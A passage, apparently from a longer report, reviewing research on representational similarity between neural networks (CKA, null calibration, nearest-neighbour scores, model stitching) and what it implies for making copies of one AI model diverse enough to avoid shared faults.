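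Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in real image classifiers restricted to two-dimensional representations. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another between cars and horses. Their test errors were almost the same, but their linear similarity was only 0.55, on a scale where 1 means that each representation is a linear transformation of the other. Their output probabilities also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The pair therefore shows that equally good networks can differ inside, but not that networks with nearly equal probabilities can. In separate tests on artificial data, wider networks became more alike, as the convergence view predicts. The theory also covers only the last representation before the output.

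The follow-up *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) showed that a closer kind of agreement, between the models' logits, does guarantee similar representations. Logits are the raw scores that models convert into probabilities, and they preserve the differences between very unlikely answers. The researchers trained "student" networks to imitate a teacher on an artificial task with seven labels. Students that learned to match the teacher's probabilities equalled its accuracy of 99.9%, but their linear similarity to it was only 0.58, compared with 0.999 for students that matched its logits. In a test with pictures of birds, the students that matched probabilities kept almost none of the teacher's information about features such as crest colour in a form that a linear formula could read.

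This suggests that training a new network from random weights to imitate the template's answers could produce variety that ordinary copying can't. The new network could behave much like the template but differ internally. Each one would require its own training run, and an imitation good enough to do the same job might well repeat the template's mistakes.

### Similar representations with different uses

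Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how a network's representations relate to what it computes. They derived equations for the complete set of solutions to a given task in two-layer linear networks, a simple case of the deep linear networks in Ziyin and Chuang's theorem. For a task that required learning where items belong in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the network's internal representations of the items in the shape of an elephant, and the outputs were still correct. They also reshaped an ordinary, non-linear network trained on handwritten digits so that its activity for 1,024 digits resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

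Two networks can also have identical representations but compute different functions. Suppose the first layer of each network records a parcel's weight and value. One network's second layer uses the weight to calculate postage, and the other's uses the value to calculate insurance. Their first-layer representations would get a perfect similarity score, but their outputs may be unrelated. Braun and colleagues found in simulations that how well one network's representation predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

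Even so, networks that use a representation differently can share a weakness in it. If a disguised parcel causes the first layer to record the wrong weight, both networks receive that wrong weight. Only the postage will be wrong, because the second network's task doesn't depend on weight, but the second network would be just as vulnerable if its task changed to depend on it.

The elephants don't show that normal training produces such different representations, because Braun and colleagues had to put them there deliberately. They also proved that solutions hold up best against random noise in the weights when the pattern of similarities in their representations depends entirely on the training data. These solutions have no such advantage on new data or noisy inputs. Braun and colleagues left open which solutions training reaches. Ziyin and Chuang proved a theorem on that question, and the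 result is close to the convergence view.

In principle, an operator could also give each copy different representations by transforming its layers, without retraining it or changing its behaviour. That might hinder an attacker who had learned to manipulate one copy's internal activity directly. It would not protect against a deceptive photograph or a persuasive argument, because every copy would still respond identically.

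### Language models before and after a decision

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) is the most direct challenge to convergence in language models. Usama and Chang gave 14 models, each with between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, 800 problems drawn equally from mathematics, science, common sense and a test of popular misconceptions. They recorded each model's representation of the last token of the question at every layer, then compared all 91 pairs of models using CKA. They also tested two models with about 70 billion weights to check whether the main result held at a larger size.

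The models were more alike on the problems they got wrong. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. A nearest-neighbour measure showed the same pattern, as did the two larger models. Usama and Chang consider this the reverse of what the platonic representation hypothesis predicts, since models that capture reality correctly should be the ones that agree. Based on a correlation in six models, they suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard question, so that what each model has learned makes less difference.

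Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on the easy problems and 0.76 on the hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, while questions in other subjects can be answered in several ways. This resembles Huh and colleagues' argument that demanding tasks leave few adequate solutions. However, Usama and Chang proposed their explanation after seeing the results, and the difference between hard and easy problems also varied across the other subjects. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science and 0.084 in the test of misconceptions, but by only 0.007 in common sense.

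Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple formula could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and CKA fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that language models take in a question similarly but produce their answers differently.

To test whether models use what they share, researchers trained a formula on one model's representations to predict whether that model would succeed, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models shared only a little of this information. Removing the information from a model's representations changed 1.5% of the model's answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one.

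These figures, and the gap between 0.830 and 0.897 in particular, are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang didn't correct CKA for the similarity that unrelated networks can show by chance. In their own comparison, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones scored 0.612. They infer that a shared design makes models alike and training then makes them less so, which would fit the falling consistency that Mehrer and colleagues saw. But earlier work with CKA, which Mehrer and colleagues summarise, found that trained image networks were more alike than untrained ones.

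The drop after the decision is hard to reconcile with the average CKA of 0.917 that Usama and Chang report for deep layers, which probably include many of the layers after the decision. The division into easy and hard problems may also be unreliable. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights solved 51% of the problems, while a much smaller model of the same family solved 55%. Perhaps some models gave correct answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. The drop after the decision is the more promising finding because it is much larger than the gap between hard and easy problems, but it needs repeating with a corrected score.

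### Similarity where networks fail

If models are more alike on the problems they fail, that counts against the idea that convergence leads to a true picture of the world. It could also count against diversity as a defence, because attackers look for failures, and a clan whose members differed mainly when they were right would vary where variety was least useful. Usama and Chang themselves warn that convergence may reflect "shared failure modes rather than shared truth". Edamadaka and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their models unfamiliar molecules.

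However, two models with similar representations can still choose different wrong answers. Average CKA was 0.951 on problems where two language models gave different answers, and 0.906 where they gave the same one. Such differences would help against an attacker who wanted every copy to take one particular action, such as approving a payment, but not much against one who only wanted the copies to stop working properly. The study also used hard problems, whereas adversarial examples are usually easy inputs that someone has altered, and models may fail differently on the two.

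These findings are also hard to apply to copies. The networks that Mehrer and colleagues compared differed most in their later layers, and so did Usama and Chang's models. Copies of one template start out identical even in those layers, so later training would have to create differences that the networks in those studies had from the start or developed over a whole training run.

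## What the similarity scores show after correction

Usama and Chang's untrained models had a high CKA even though they had learned nothing, so a trained pair with the same score might have little in common. To measure how much a pair shares, researchers need to know what two unrelated networks would score and count only the excess. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) developed such a correction in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and applied it to the evidence for convergence. Most of the trend in CKA disappeared, but the trend in nearest neighbours remained. Two later papers dispute what the remaining trend means.

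### What each score compares

Let *X* be a table of one network's representations of *n* inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let *Y* be the corresponding table for the other network. We subtract each column's average from its entries. The size of a table, ‖*X*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns exchanged.

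- Canonical correlation finds the mixture of *X*'s columns and the mixture of *Y*'s columns that correlate most strongly across the inputs, then a second pair of mixtures uncorrelated with the first, and so on. SVCCA does this after discarding the directions in which the inputs vary least. Its score is the average of the correlations, (ρ₁ + … + ρᵣ) / *r*.
- CKA starts from the inner products of every two inputs, *K* = *XX*ᵀ in one network and *L* = *YY*ᵀ in the other. The score is Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²), which equals ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).
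- The Procrustes method rotates or reflects *Y* until it fits *X* as closely as possible. The distance that remains is the minimum of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖ over all rotations and reflections *Q*. Dividing it by ‖*Y*‖ and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score.
- The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the list of each input's *k* closest inputs.

| Score | What has to match | What makes no difference |
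|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | The main directions of variation | Rotating, stretching or mixing those directions |
| CKA | The inner products of all pairs of inputs | Rotation and a uniform change of scale |
| Procrustes | The position of every input | Rotation and reflection |
| Nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each other | Any change that keeps the same neighbours, whatever happens to the distances |

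The scores can differ widely for the same pair of networks. Suppose network A's representation has two independent directions of equal spread, and network B's is the same except that one direction is ten times as long. Canonical correlation gives this pair a perfect 1, CKA gives 0.71, and Procrustes gives 0.10.

In *SVCCA* (2017), Raghu and colleagues introduced a similarity score and used it to follow networks during training. They found that the early layers settled into their final form first. In *Insights on Representational Similarity in Neural Networks with Canonical Correlation* (2018), Morcos and colleagues gave more weight to a representation's most important directions. They found that networks that generalised were more alike than networks that had memorised their training examples, and that wide networks were more alike than narrow ones. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations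 Revisited* (2019), Kornblith and colleagues objected that canonical correlation means little once a layer has more units than there are inputs, because a linear formula can then turn almost any representation into any other. They proposed CKA instead, which matched corresponding layers in networks with different random starts. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding and colleagues checked the scores against how networks behave. They found weaknesses in every score, though the much older Procrustes method did surprisingly well.

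### Why unrelated networks score above zero

Kornblith's objection to canonical correlation also applies to CKA, in a milder form. Suppose two networks have *d* units each, and every unit produces independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. *X*ᵀ*Y* has *d*² entries, one for each pair of units, and none is exactly zero, because even unrelated columns of numbers correlate slightly by chance. After division by *n* − 1, each entry has an average square of 1/(*n* − 1), so the squares add up to about *d*²/(*n* − 1). The two terms in the denominator, after the same division, are each about √*d* when *n* is large. CKA is therefore about *d*/(*n* − 1) for two unrelated networks.

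The denominator also grows in wider layers, so the result is closer to *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, two sets of random numbers would score about 0.06 in layers of 64 units, 0.43 in layers of 768 and 0.80 in layers of 4,096. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an account of the research from Brbić's university, gives a more intuitive reason. In a space with very many dimensions, unrelated points can be almost equally far apart. The representations of two unrelated networks then match trivially, because in both networks each input is similar only to itself.

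Width also inflates the scores of networks that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as layers get wider, however weak the true similarity is. In their model, a pair with a true CKA of 0.25 would score about 0.63 if each layer had as many units as there were inputs. The units in real layers are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. When the researchers compared trained vision transformers on the same 1,024 images, wider pairs needed a larger correction.

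Nearest-neighbour scores largely avoid this problem. Their chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) whatever the width, and the researcher chooses *k*.

This weakens Usama and Chang's finding of higher CKA on hard problems more than their finding that CKA falls after the decision. If there were fewer hard problems than easy ones, the hard set would have had a higher baseline, which could explain its higher CKA. The fall is much harder to explain this way, because the layers of a transformer normally all have the same width.

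Researchers often compare every pair of layers in two networks and report only the highest score, which also inflates similarity. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 have 384 such pairs. Some pairs score higher by chance, so the highest score is well above the average even if the networks are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues show that this excess is at most proportional to σ√(log *M*), where *M* is the number of pairs and σ measures how much the scores vary by chance. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their uncorrected CKA would be higher even if they were no more alike than weaker models.

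### Correcting a score by shuffling

Formulas for the chance level depend on assumptions that real networks don't satisfy. Gröger and colleagues instead measure the chance level directly, a method they call null calibration.

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired. If the analysis reports the best of many pairs of layers, use that best score. Call it *s*.
2. Shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that the cat in one network lines up with, say, the truck in the other. Apply the same shuffle to every layer. Each network still arranges the inputs exactly as before, but the pairing between the networks is now random.
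3. Compute the score again in the same way, including any search for the best layers. Repeat this with at least 200 different shuffles.
4. Sort *s* and the shuffled scores from lowest to highest, and let *τ* be the value 95% of the way up. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
5. The calibrated score is (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or 0 if that is negative.

A perfect score of 1 stays at 1, and a score that chance could easily produce becomes 0. Step 3 has to include the search for the best layers, because when the researchers corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, unrelated networks still scored higher the more layers they had.

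For example, the five photographs of a cat, a dog, a horse, a car and a truck had a nearest-neighbour score of 0.7. Five items have only 120 possible orders, so we can try them all instead of sampling. The score is 0.7 in 40 of them and never higher, so *τ* is 0.7 and the calibrated score is (0.7 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0. A third of the shuffles do as well as the correct pairing, compared with 12% when every list of neighbours came from a separate random draw. The share is higher with shuffling because it keeps network B's circle intact, which makes high scores more common.

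On the same photographs, the correct pairing has a CKA of 0.64, but the average over all 120 orders is 0.35, and 30 of them score at least 0.64. The correct pairing's score is below the threshold of 0.70, so the calibrated CKA is also 0. With 1,000 photographs and *k* = 10, though, calibration would hardly change a nearest-neighbour score of 0.7.

### The trend across 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues revisited Huh and colleagues' comparison of pictures with captions, using 12 language models, 17 vision models and 1,024 Wikipedia images. They took the highest score over all layers for each of the 204 language-vision pairs, then measured how strongly these scores correlated with the language models' ranking by ability, before and after calibration. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the pairs, because that score takes much longer to calibrate.

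| Score | Correlation with language ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with self-similarity removed | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The rise in CKA therefore came largely from the size of the models. Gröger and colleagues say that the trend disappears, which is a little strong for a correlation of 0.45, although the version of CKA without self-similarity supports their claim. All 204 pairs were still more alike than chance by both kinds of score, so image and text models share some overall structure, but there is little sign that better models share more of it. Video models gave much the same result.

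Gröger and colleagues also used a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs and depends on how close they are. Its score was near 1 before calibration and near 0 afterwards. The networks agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on the overall arrangement of inputs. They regard it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed on the overall arrangement would also agree on neighbourhoods. Borrell and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from pictures of galaxies, without this correction.

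EPFL reports that the team contacted the platonic hypothesis's original authors before publishing, and Brbić described their response as "very constructive".

### What happens with millions of pictures

A neighbour is only the closest item available. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have few other cars to choose from, so a vision model and a language model could both pick the same one. If the collection contains thousands of cars, the vision model may pick one photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether vision and language models still agree when they have more items to choose from.

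In one test, the 1,024 starting images and captions stayed the same while the collections searched for neighbours grew, with near-duplicates removed. For a DINOv2 vision model and a small language model, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Null calibration can't account for these drops, because chance agreement is tiny in such large collections. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times what chance would produce, but the two models' lists of ten share, on average, less than one item in a hundred.

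The score remained stable when *k* grew with the collection, so that the neighbours were always the closest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories and little else. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so in their view the "local" agreement that survived Gröger's correction was coarse too. Similarly, the trend with language ability was clear with 1,024 items, vanished with a million items and *k* = 10, and returned when *k* was 1% of the million.

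Poor captions don't explain the decline. When another AI model rewrote the captions of a million images at about 500 words each, agreement was higher overall but still fell as the collection grew. Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions improved agreement. In separate tests on the ImageNet photograph collection, Koepke and colleagues found that this improvement levels off between 100 and 250 words.

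But part of the decline may come from the method. A caption can suit many pictures, and the nearest-neighbour score counts a match only if the same item is a neighbour in both models. In one experiment, the researchers gave each caption up to 12 suitable pictures. Agreement at *k* = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, so the low neighbour score didn't reflect a change in how the models arranged the material overall. A collection of 15 million pictures must also contain many that suit the same caption.

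In their ImageNet tests, Koepke and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. Agreement between image and text models was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. CKA depends mainly on the few directions in which inputs vary most, and image and text models agree best in those directions. For one pair of models, RSA was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions in each model and 0.55 with all directions included. The other directions weren't noise, because reproducing each model's full ranking required them.

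Within single ImageNet categories, where RSA compares, for example, one dog with another, image and text models reached 77–85% of the agreement between two vision models, a larger share than for the ranking as a whole. This result doesn't fit the claim that only coarse categories are shared. It seems safer to conclude that image and text models agree best on broad categories and partly on the order within them, but rarely have the same closest match in a very large collection.

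Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. They fitted a line to the 19 language models in the original study and used it to predict the scores of 36 more recent ones. When they measured ability with tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, its predictions were worse than guessing the recent models' average, because those models' agreement with DINOv2 had levelled off. The predictions were somewhat better when they measured ability with two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. On these figures, more capable language models don't keep becoming more similar to vision models, at least when the vision model stays the same.

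### Relations without distances

In Gröger's comparison, the nearest-neighbour scores are local and don't depend on distances, while CKA and Procrustes are global and do, so a difference between their results might come from either property. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adds a global score that doesn't depend on distances, along with versions of the local and global scores that do, to separate the two properties.

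Their global score uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. In the five-photograph example, network A's tree links the cat to the dog, the dog to the horse, the horse to the car and the car to the truck. The score is the share of the *n* − 1 links in a tree for *n* inputs that two networks' trees have in common. To include distances, the researchers weighted each shared neighbour or link by exp(−|log *D*ₓ − log *D*ᵧ| / *t*), where *D*ₓ and *D*ᵧ are its lengths in the two networks, adjusted for overall scale. The smaller *t* is, the more closely the lengths have to match. If they differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when *t* is 1, 0.39 when *t* is 0.1, and almost 0 when *t* is 0.01.

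On the same 204 pairs and with the same calibration, the local and global scores without distances both generally rose with model size, and their rank correlation with each other was 0.968. Adding distances reduced both scores by similar amounts. When *t* was 0.1, the local score kept 39% of its original value and the global score kept 35%. When *t* was 0.01, both kept less than 6%. A stricter rule inevitably lowers scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but the rise with model size also flattened, which is more important. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, at both scales, but much less on how far apart those items are.

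The global part of this conclusion is less secure, because a minimum spanning tree contains much local information. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. That may be why the two scores rose together so closely. The study also used only 1,024 images, so Koepke's objection about small collections applies to both scores. The result about distances is better supported, because Gröger and colleagues found the same thing with a different score. It also fits Duraphe and colleagues' finding that a redshift formula fitted to one telescope's observations failed on another's.

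### Networks that learn from the same kind of data

Most of this dispute is about comparing image models with text models, but copies of one mind would normally share the same kinds of input. The most relevant experiments for such copies are the controls Koepke and colleagues ran to check that larger collections don't lower every pair's score equally.

In two OpenLlama language models, with 3 billion and 13 billion weights, 59–62% of items had the same nearest neighbour, and this share barely changed as the collection grew from 1,024 items to a million. For the base and giant versions of DINOv2, the share was 35–45%. Agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, two vision models with different training methods, was lower but also fairly stable. Over the same range, agreement between models of the same modality fell by half at most, while agreement between image and text models fell about fiftyfold.

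Agreement on the full ranking of distances was higher still. In the ImageNet tests, RSA was about 0.95 for vision models of the same family and 0.82 for DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. When six language models from different families read the same captions, they ranked the distances within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These figures are calibrated, so width and the choice of layers don't explain them. The small networks that Mehrer and colleagues trained from different random starts were much less alike in their last layer, with a correlation of about 0.67. This could support the idea that larger networks with more data converge, but the gap may also reflect a difference in method, because Koepke and colleagues chose the best-matching layers while Mehrer and colleagues compared the same layer in each network.

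The argument about copies has a premise that independently trained networks share representations. This premise is therefore better supported than the debate over images and text suggests. But it isn't established for every kind of difference in training, because several of the most similar pairs were models of different sizes from the same series, which probably shared much of their training.

Even these pairs weren't interchangeable. The two OpenLlama models had different nearest neighbours for about 40% of items, and the two DINOv2 models for more than half. Vision models' lists of ten neighbours overlapped by 73–82% when the collection contained 20 pictures from each ImageNet category, but by only 48–68% when it contained one. The overlap was higher with 20 because every model's list was filled with pictures from the same category. With one, all the neighbours came from other categories,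 and the models differed more in which of those were closest.

To tell whether a clan had become more diverse, an operator would need a different baseline from Gröger's. Null calibration measures how far two networks are from being unrelated, but copies start out identical. They score 1 on every measure here, and calibration leaves that score unchanged. It would be more useful to compare copies whose training was deliberately varied with copies that had continued learning in the ordinary way. The operator would also need a large and finely graded set of inputs, since a small set could miss the fine distinctions that varied training had changed and make the copies look almost identical.

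## Joining parts of separately trained networks

Similarity scores compare how two networks arrange the same inputs, but they don't test whether one network could use the other's arrangement. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced a more practical test, now called stitching, which joins the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another and counts the hybrid's mistakes. These hybrids often work almost as well as the original networks. However, later experiments produced working hybrids from networks that rely on quite different information, so a working hybrid is weaker evidence than it first seemed that two networks share the same flaws.

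### How stitching works

1. Take two trained networks. Keep the early layers of the first, the sender, and the late layers of the second, the receiver.
2. Freeze both halves, so that further training can't change their weights.
3. Put a small connecting layer between them. It is usually linear, meaning that each number it passes on is a weighted sum of the numbers it receives.
4. Train only the connecting layer, normally to make the hybrid give correct answers on the receiver's task.
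5. Test the hybrid on new examples. The stitching penalty is the hybrid's error minus the receiver's own error.

The hybrid computes *B*(*s*(*A*(*x*))), where *A* is the sender's early layers, *s* the connecting layer and *B* the receiver's late layers. The penalty is the lowest error that any allowed *s* can reach, minus the error of the intact receiver. If the intact receiver gets 10% of the examples wrong and the hybrid with the best *s* gets 13% wrong, the penalty is three percentage points.

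Suppose the receiver's late layers use two numbers, a parcel's weight and its value, but the sender records their sum and their difference. The connecting layer can recover the weight by adding the sender's two numbers and halving the result, and the value by subtracting the difference from the sum and halving the result, so the penalty is zero. If the sender records only the weight, no connecting layer can recover the value. The receiver can still calculate postage from the weight, but it can't calculate insurance, which requires the value. The penalty therefore depends on both what the sender records and what the receiver uses.

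Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, argue that stitching has an advantage over CKA. Adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with another network's, although nothing useful has changed, while a connecting layer can give those columns no weight. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, because the penalty is negative when the sender's layers improve on those they replace, whereas CKA gives the same score in both directions.

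The connecting layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task itself. Bansal and colleagues found that retraining all of the receiver's late layers could produce good results even with an untrained sender, which would make the test useless. To check their linear connecting layers, they stitched an untrained sender to a trained receiver and found a high penalty, especially at later layers.

### Different data, starts and objectives

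Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet as the receiver and three similar networks as senders. One sender was trained on the same ImageNet photographs as AlexNet, another on the Places collection of scenes, and the third on a mixture of the two. The table gives the share of ImageNet test pictures that each hybrid misclassified. AlexNet alone misclassified 43%.

| Networks joined at | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Mixed sender |
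|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a connecting layer, the hybrids misclassified more than 99% of images, about as bad as guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With one, the first layers were interchangeable regardless of the sender's training data. At layer 5, the penalty was 22 points for the sender trained on Places but only nine for the sender trained on mixed data. Training on different data can therefore make later layers less compatible, though sharing some of the data removes much of the effect. An operator who trained each copy on its own material as well as a common curriculum might get less variety than the separate material suggests.

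Bansal and colleagues tried a wider range of training differences. For each of six designs, they trained pairs of networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They could join every pair at every layer they tested, with a penalty of at most about three points. Networks trained on separate sets of pictures gave a similar result. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that almost any two networks can be joined this way if ordinary training produced them from the same design and kind of data.

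Changing the training objective also made little difference. Some ImageNet networks learned their representations without labels and used labels only to train a simple final classifier. When they were the senders to a network trained entirely with labels, the penalty was up to five points. In a smaller pair of this kind, trained on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded three points. One network may therefore be able to use another's representation even when their similarity score is low.

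Bansal and colleagues also trained senders on less informative labels. One sender learned only to separate animals from objects, and others learned from labels of which 10%, 50% or all were random. The first half of each sender's layers worked as well in the hybrid as the receiver's own, except when all the labels were random. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem for linear networks predicts that different labels can prevent perfect agreement. In Bansal and colleagues' networks, the labels mattered mostly in the later half of the layers.

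Layers from a better-trained network could improve the network that received them. Layers trained on 25,000 pictures raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one. Layers that had gone through the training pictures 160 times also worked in a version of the same network saved after 80 passes. A copy that keeps learning the same material would probably stay compatible with its earlier saved states.

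Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, independently reached similar results. For each of three image network designs, they joined networks that differed only in their random initialization. The worst hybrid, joined after the first layer, had 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Lenc and Vedaldi's networks had been most compatible at that layer, so early layers are not always the easiest to exchange. Wider versions of the same network gave better hybrids, which fits the view that larger networks are more alike.

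In another experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the connecting layer to lower CKA while keeping the answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, although even separately trained networks averaged about 0.9 after ordinary stitching. A hybrid can therefore work well without high CKA. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on a hybrid's error from kernel alignment, a family of scores that includes CKA, so high alignment can guarantee a good hybrid under the theory's assumptions.

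### Hybrids that should not have worked

A low penalty became weaker evidence of shared understanding when researchers successfully joined layers they had not expected to match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small image networks with between ten and eighteen layers. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, trying every combination of the points between blocks of layers. Late layers of the sender also fitted much earlier points in the receiver, with accuracy near 90%, although the researchers had expected each point to fit only one or two points at about the same depth. Such a hybrid processes a picture almost to the end in the sender, then repeats many of the same stages in the receiver.

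Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The networks may keep most of the picture's detail throughout, so a connecting layer can reconstruct what an earlier layer would have received. Alternatively, the connecting layer may "hack" the receiver by producing activity that the receiver would never produce itself but that still leads to the right answer. To check, the researchers compared the connecting layer's output with the receiver's normal activity. The difference was usually larger than for a connecting layer trained to imitate that activity, but not consistently enough to settle the question.

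In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) joined networks after controlling what information each had learned to use. They put digits on coloured backgrounds, with a particular colour for each digit, so that a network could classify the pictures by shape or by colour. The receiver had learned to use only shape. One sender had learned only from plain coloured squares without digits. The hybrid of this sender and the receiver was still more accurate than the receiver alone, wherever they joined the two.

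The connecting layer might still have used some information about shape from that sender. Smith and colleagues therefore trained and tested another connecting layer on coloured squares alone, with a receiver that had learned from grey digits. The squares did not differ in shape, but the hybrid classified every one correctly, compared with 99% for the intact receiver on digits. They then replaced the sender with a random list of numbers for each of the ten classes, adding random variation to produce thousands of examples. With a connecting layer, the receiver could classify these too. Smith and colleagues also report successful hybrids between networks trained on ImageNet and on birdsong.

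Linear algebra helps explain these results. Suppose a representation already sorts its inputs into ten tight groups, with centres *c*₁ to *c*₁₀. If none of these centres is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix *S* maps each centre to any chosen target, including the receiver's own centres for zeros, ones and so on. Random centres almost always meet this condition when a layer has at least ten units. The connecting layer then only has to learn ten correspondences, such as "red means zero", which the labels supply. Stitching layers for image networks are more restricted, because they apply the same weights at every position, but they are evidently flexible enough.

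An untrained sender is a poor control for this problem. Its representation usually doesn't sort the inputs by class, so the connecting layer fails, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the layer is too weak to invent correspondences. The problem is worse for late layers, where a trained network has already done most of the sorting. Hybrids joined early, on tasks with many categories, are harder to explain this way. But Smith and colleagues successfully stitched clustered noise into networks trained on ImageNet, so having many categories doesn't fully prevent the problem.

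In the coloured-digit experiment, a network that judges by colour misreads a zero on the wrong background, while one that judges by shape does not. Despite these different weaknesses, stitching the two together produces almost no penalty on the original pictures. An operator who used ordinary stitching to check a clan of copies for shared faults could therefore mistake a usefully varied clan for a uniform one.

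### Making the test stricter

The connecting layer can also learn without labels. In direct matching, a researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and finds the linear map that best reproduces the receiver's activity from the sender's. This map is the matrix *M* that minimizes ‖*XM* − *Y*‖, where *X* and *Y* are the tables of the sender's and receiver's representations. The researcher then puts *M* into the hybrid and measures the hybrid's accuracy. A sender that records only colour can't reproduce activity that depends on shape, unless each colour always appears with the same shape in the pictures.

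Direct matching can be too strict, however. In Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments it often worked fairly well, but the hybrid's accuracy collapsed at several layers. A connecting layer trained for accuracy worked at those same layers. The fitting procedure treats all errors alike, but a small error in one direction may change the receiver's answer much more than a large error in another. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) still recommends direct matching as a compromise between comparing representations and comparing answers.

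*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a compromise between the two kinds of training. Its method, functional latent alignment, trains the connecting layer to make the receiver's remaining layers, up to the one before the output, behave as they would in the intact receiver. The connecting layer doesn't have to reproduce every detail at the join, but producing correct answers isn't enough. The paper attributes Smith's results to the fact that ordinary stitching doesn't account for which changes in an input each network ignores. For instance, a shape network ignores a change of background, and a colour network ignores a change of digit. Testing a hybrid on pictures with mismatched colours and digits should therefore expose the difference.

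The test is even simpler for copies of one template, which can at first exchange layers without any connecting layer because their weights are identical. As the copies learn different things, an operator could track how much accuracy drops after a direct exchange, and how much of that loss a directly matched connecting layer recovers. Any recovered accuracy would mean only that the copies had come to encode the same information differently. The remaining loss would be better evidence of a real difference, although it could also come from a poor fit.

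### Describing an input by its distance from landmarks

Stitching requires training a new connecting layer for every pair of networks. Moschella and colleagues avoided this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). They describe each input by how similar its representation is to those of a few fixed examples, called anchors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

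Suppose network A places a cat at 10° and two anchors, a dog and a car, at 40° and 130°. The cat is 30° from the dog and 120° from the car, so its relative representation is the cosines of those angles, (0.87, −0.50). If network B has the same arrangement rotated by 90°, all three positions change but the cosines don't. Late layers trained on such cosines from network A can therefore work on those from network B without further training.

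The method works only to the extent that the angles match in the two networks. It also needs some paired data, since both networks have to process the same anchors. A researcher with access to both networks can produce this data, but an attacker who has stolen only one network's stored representations might not be able to.

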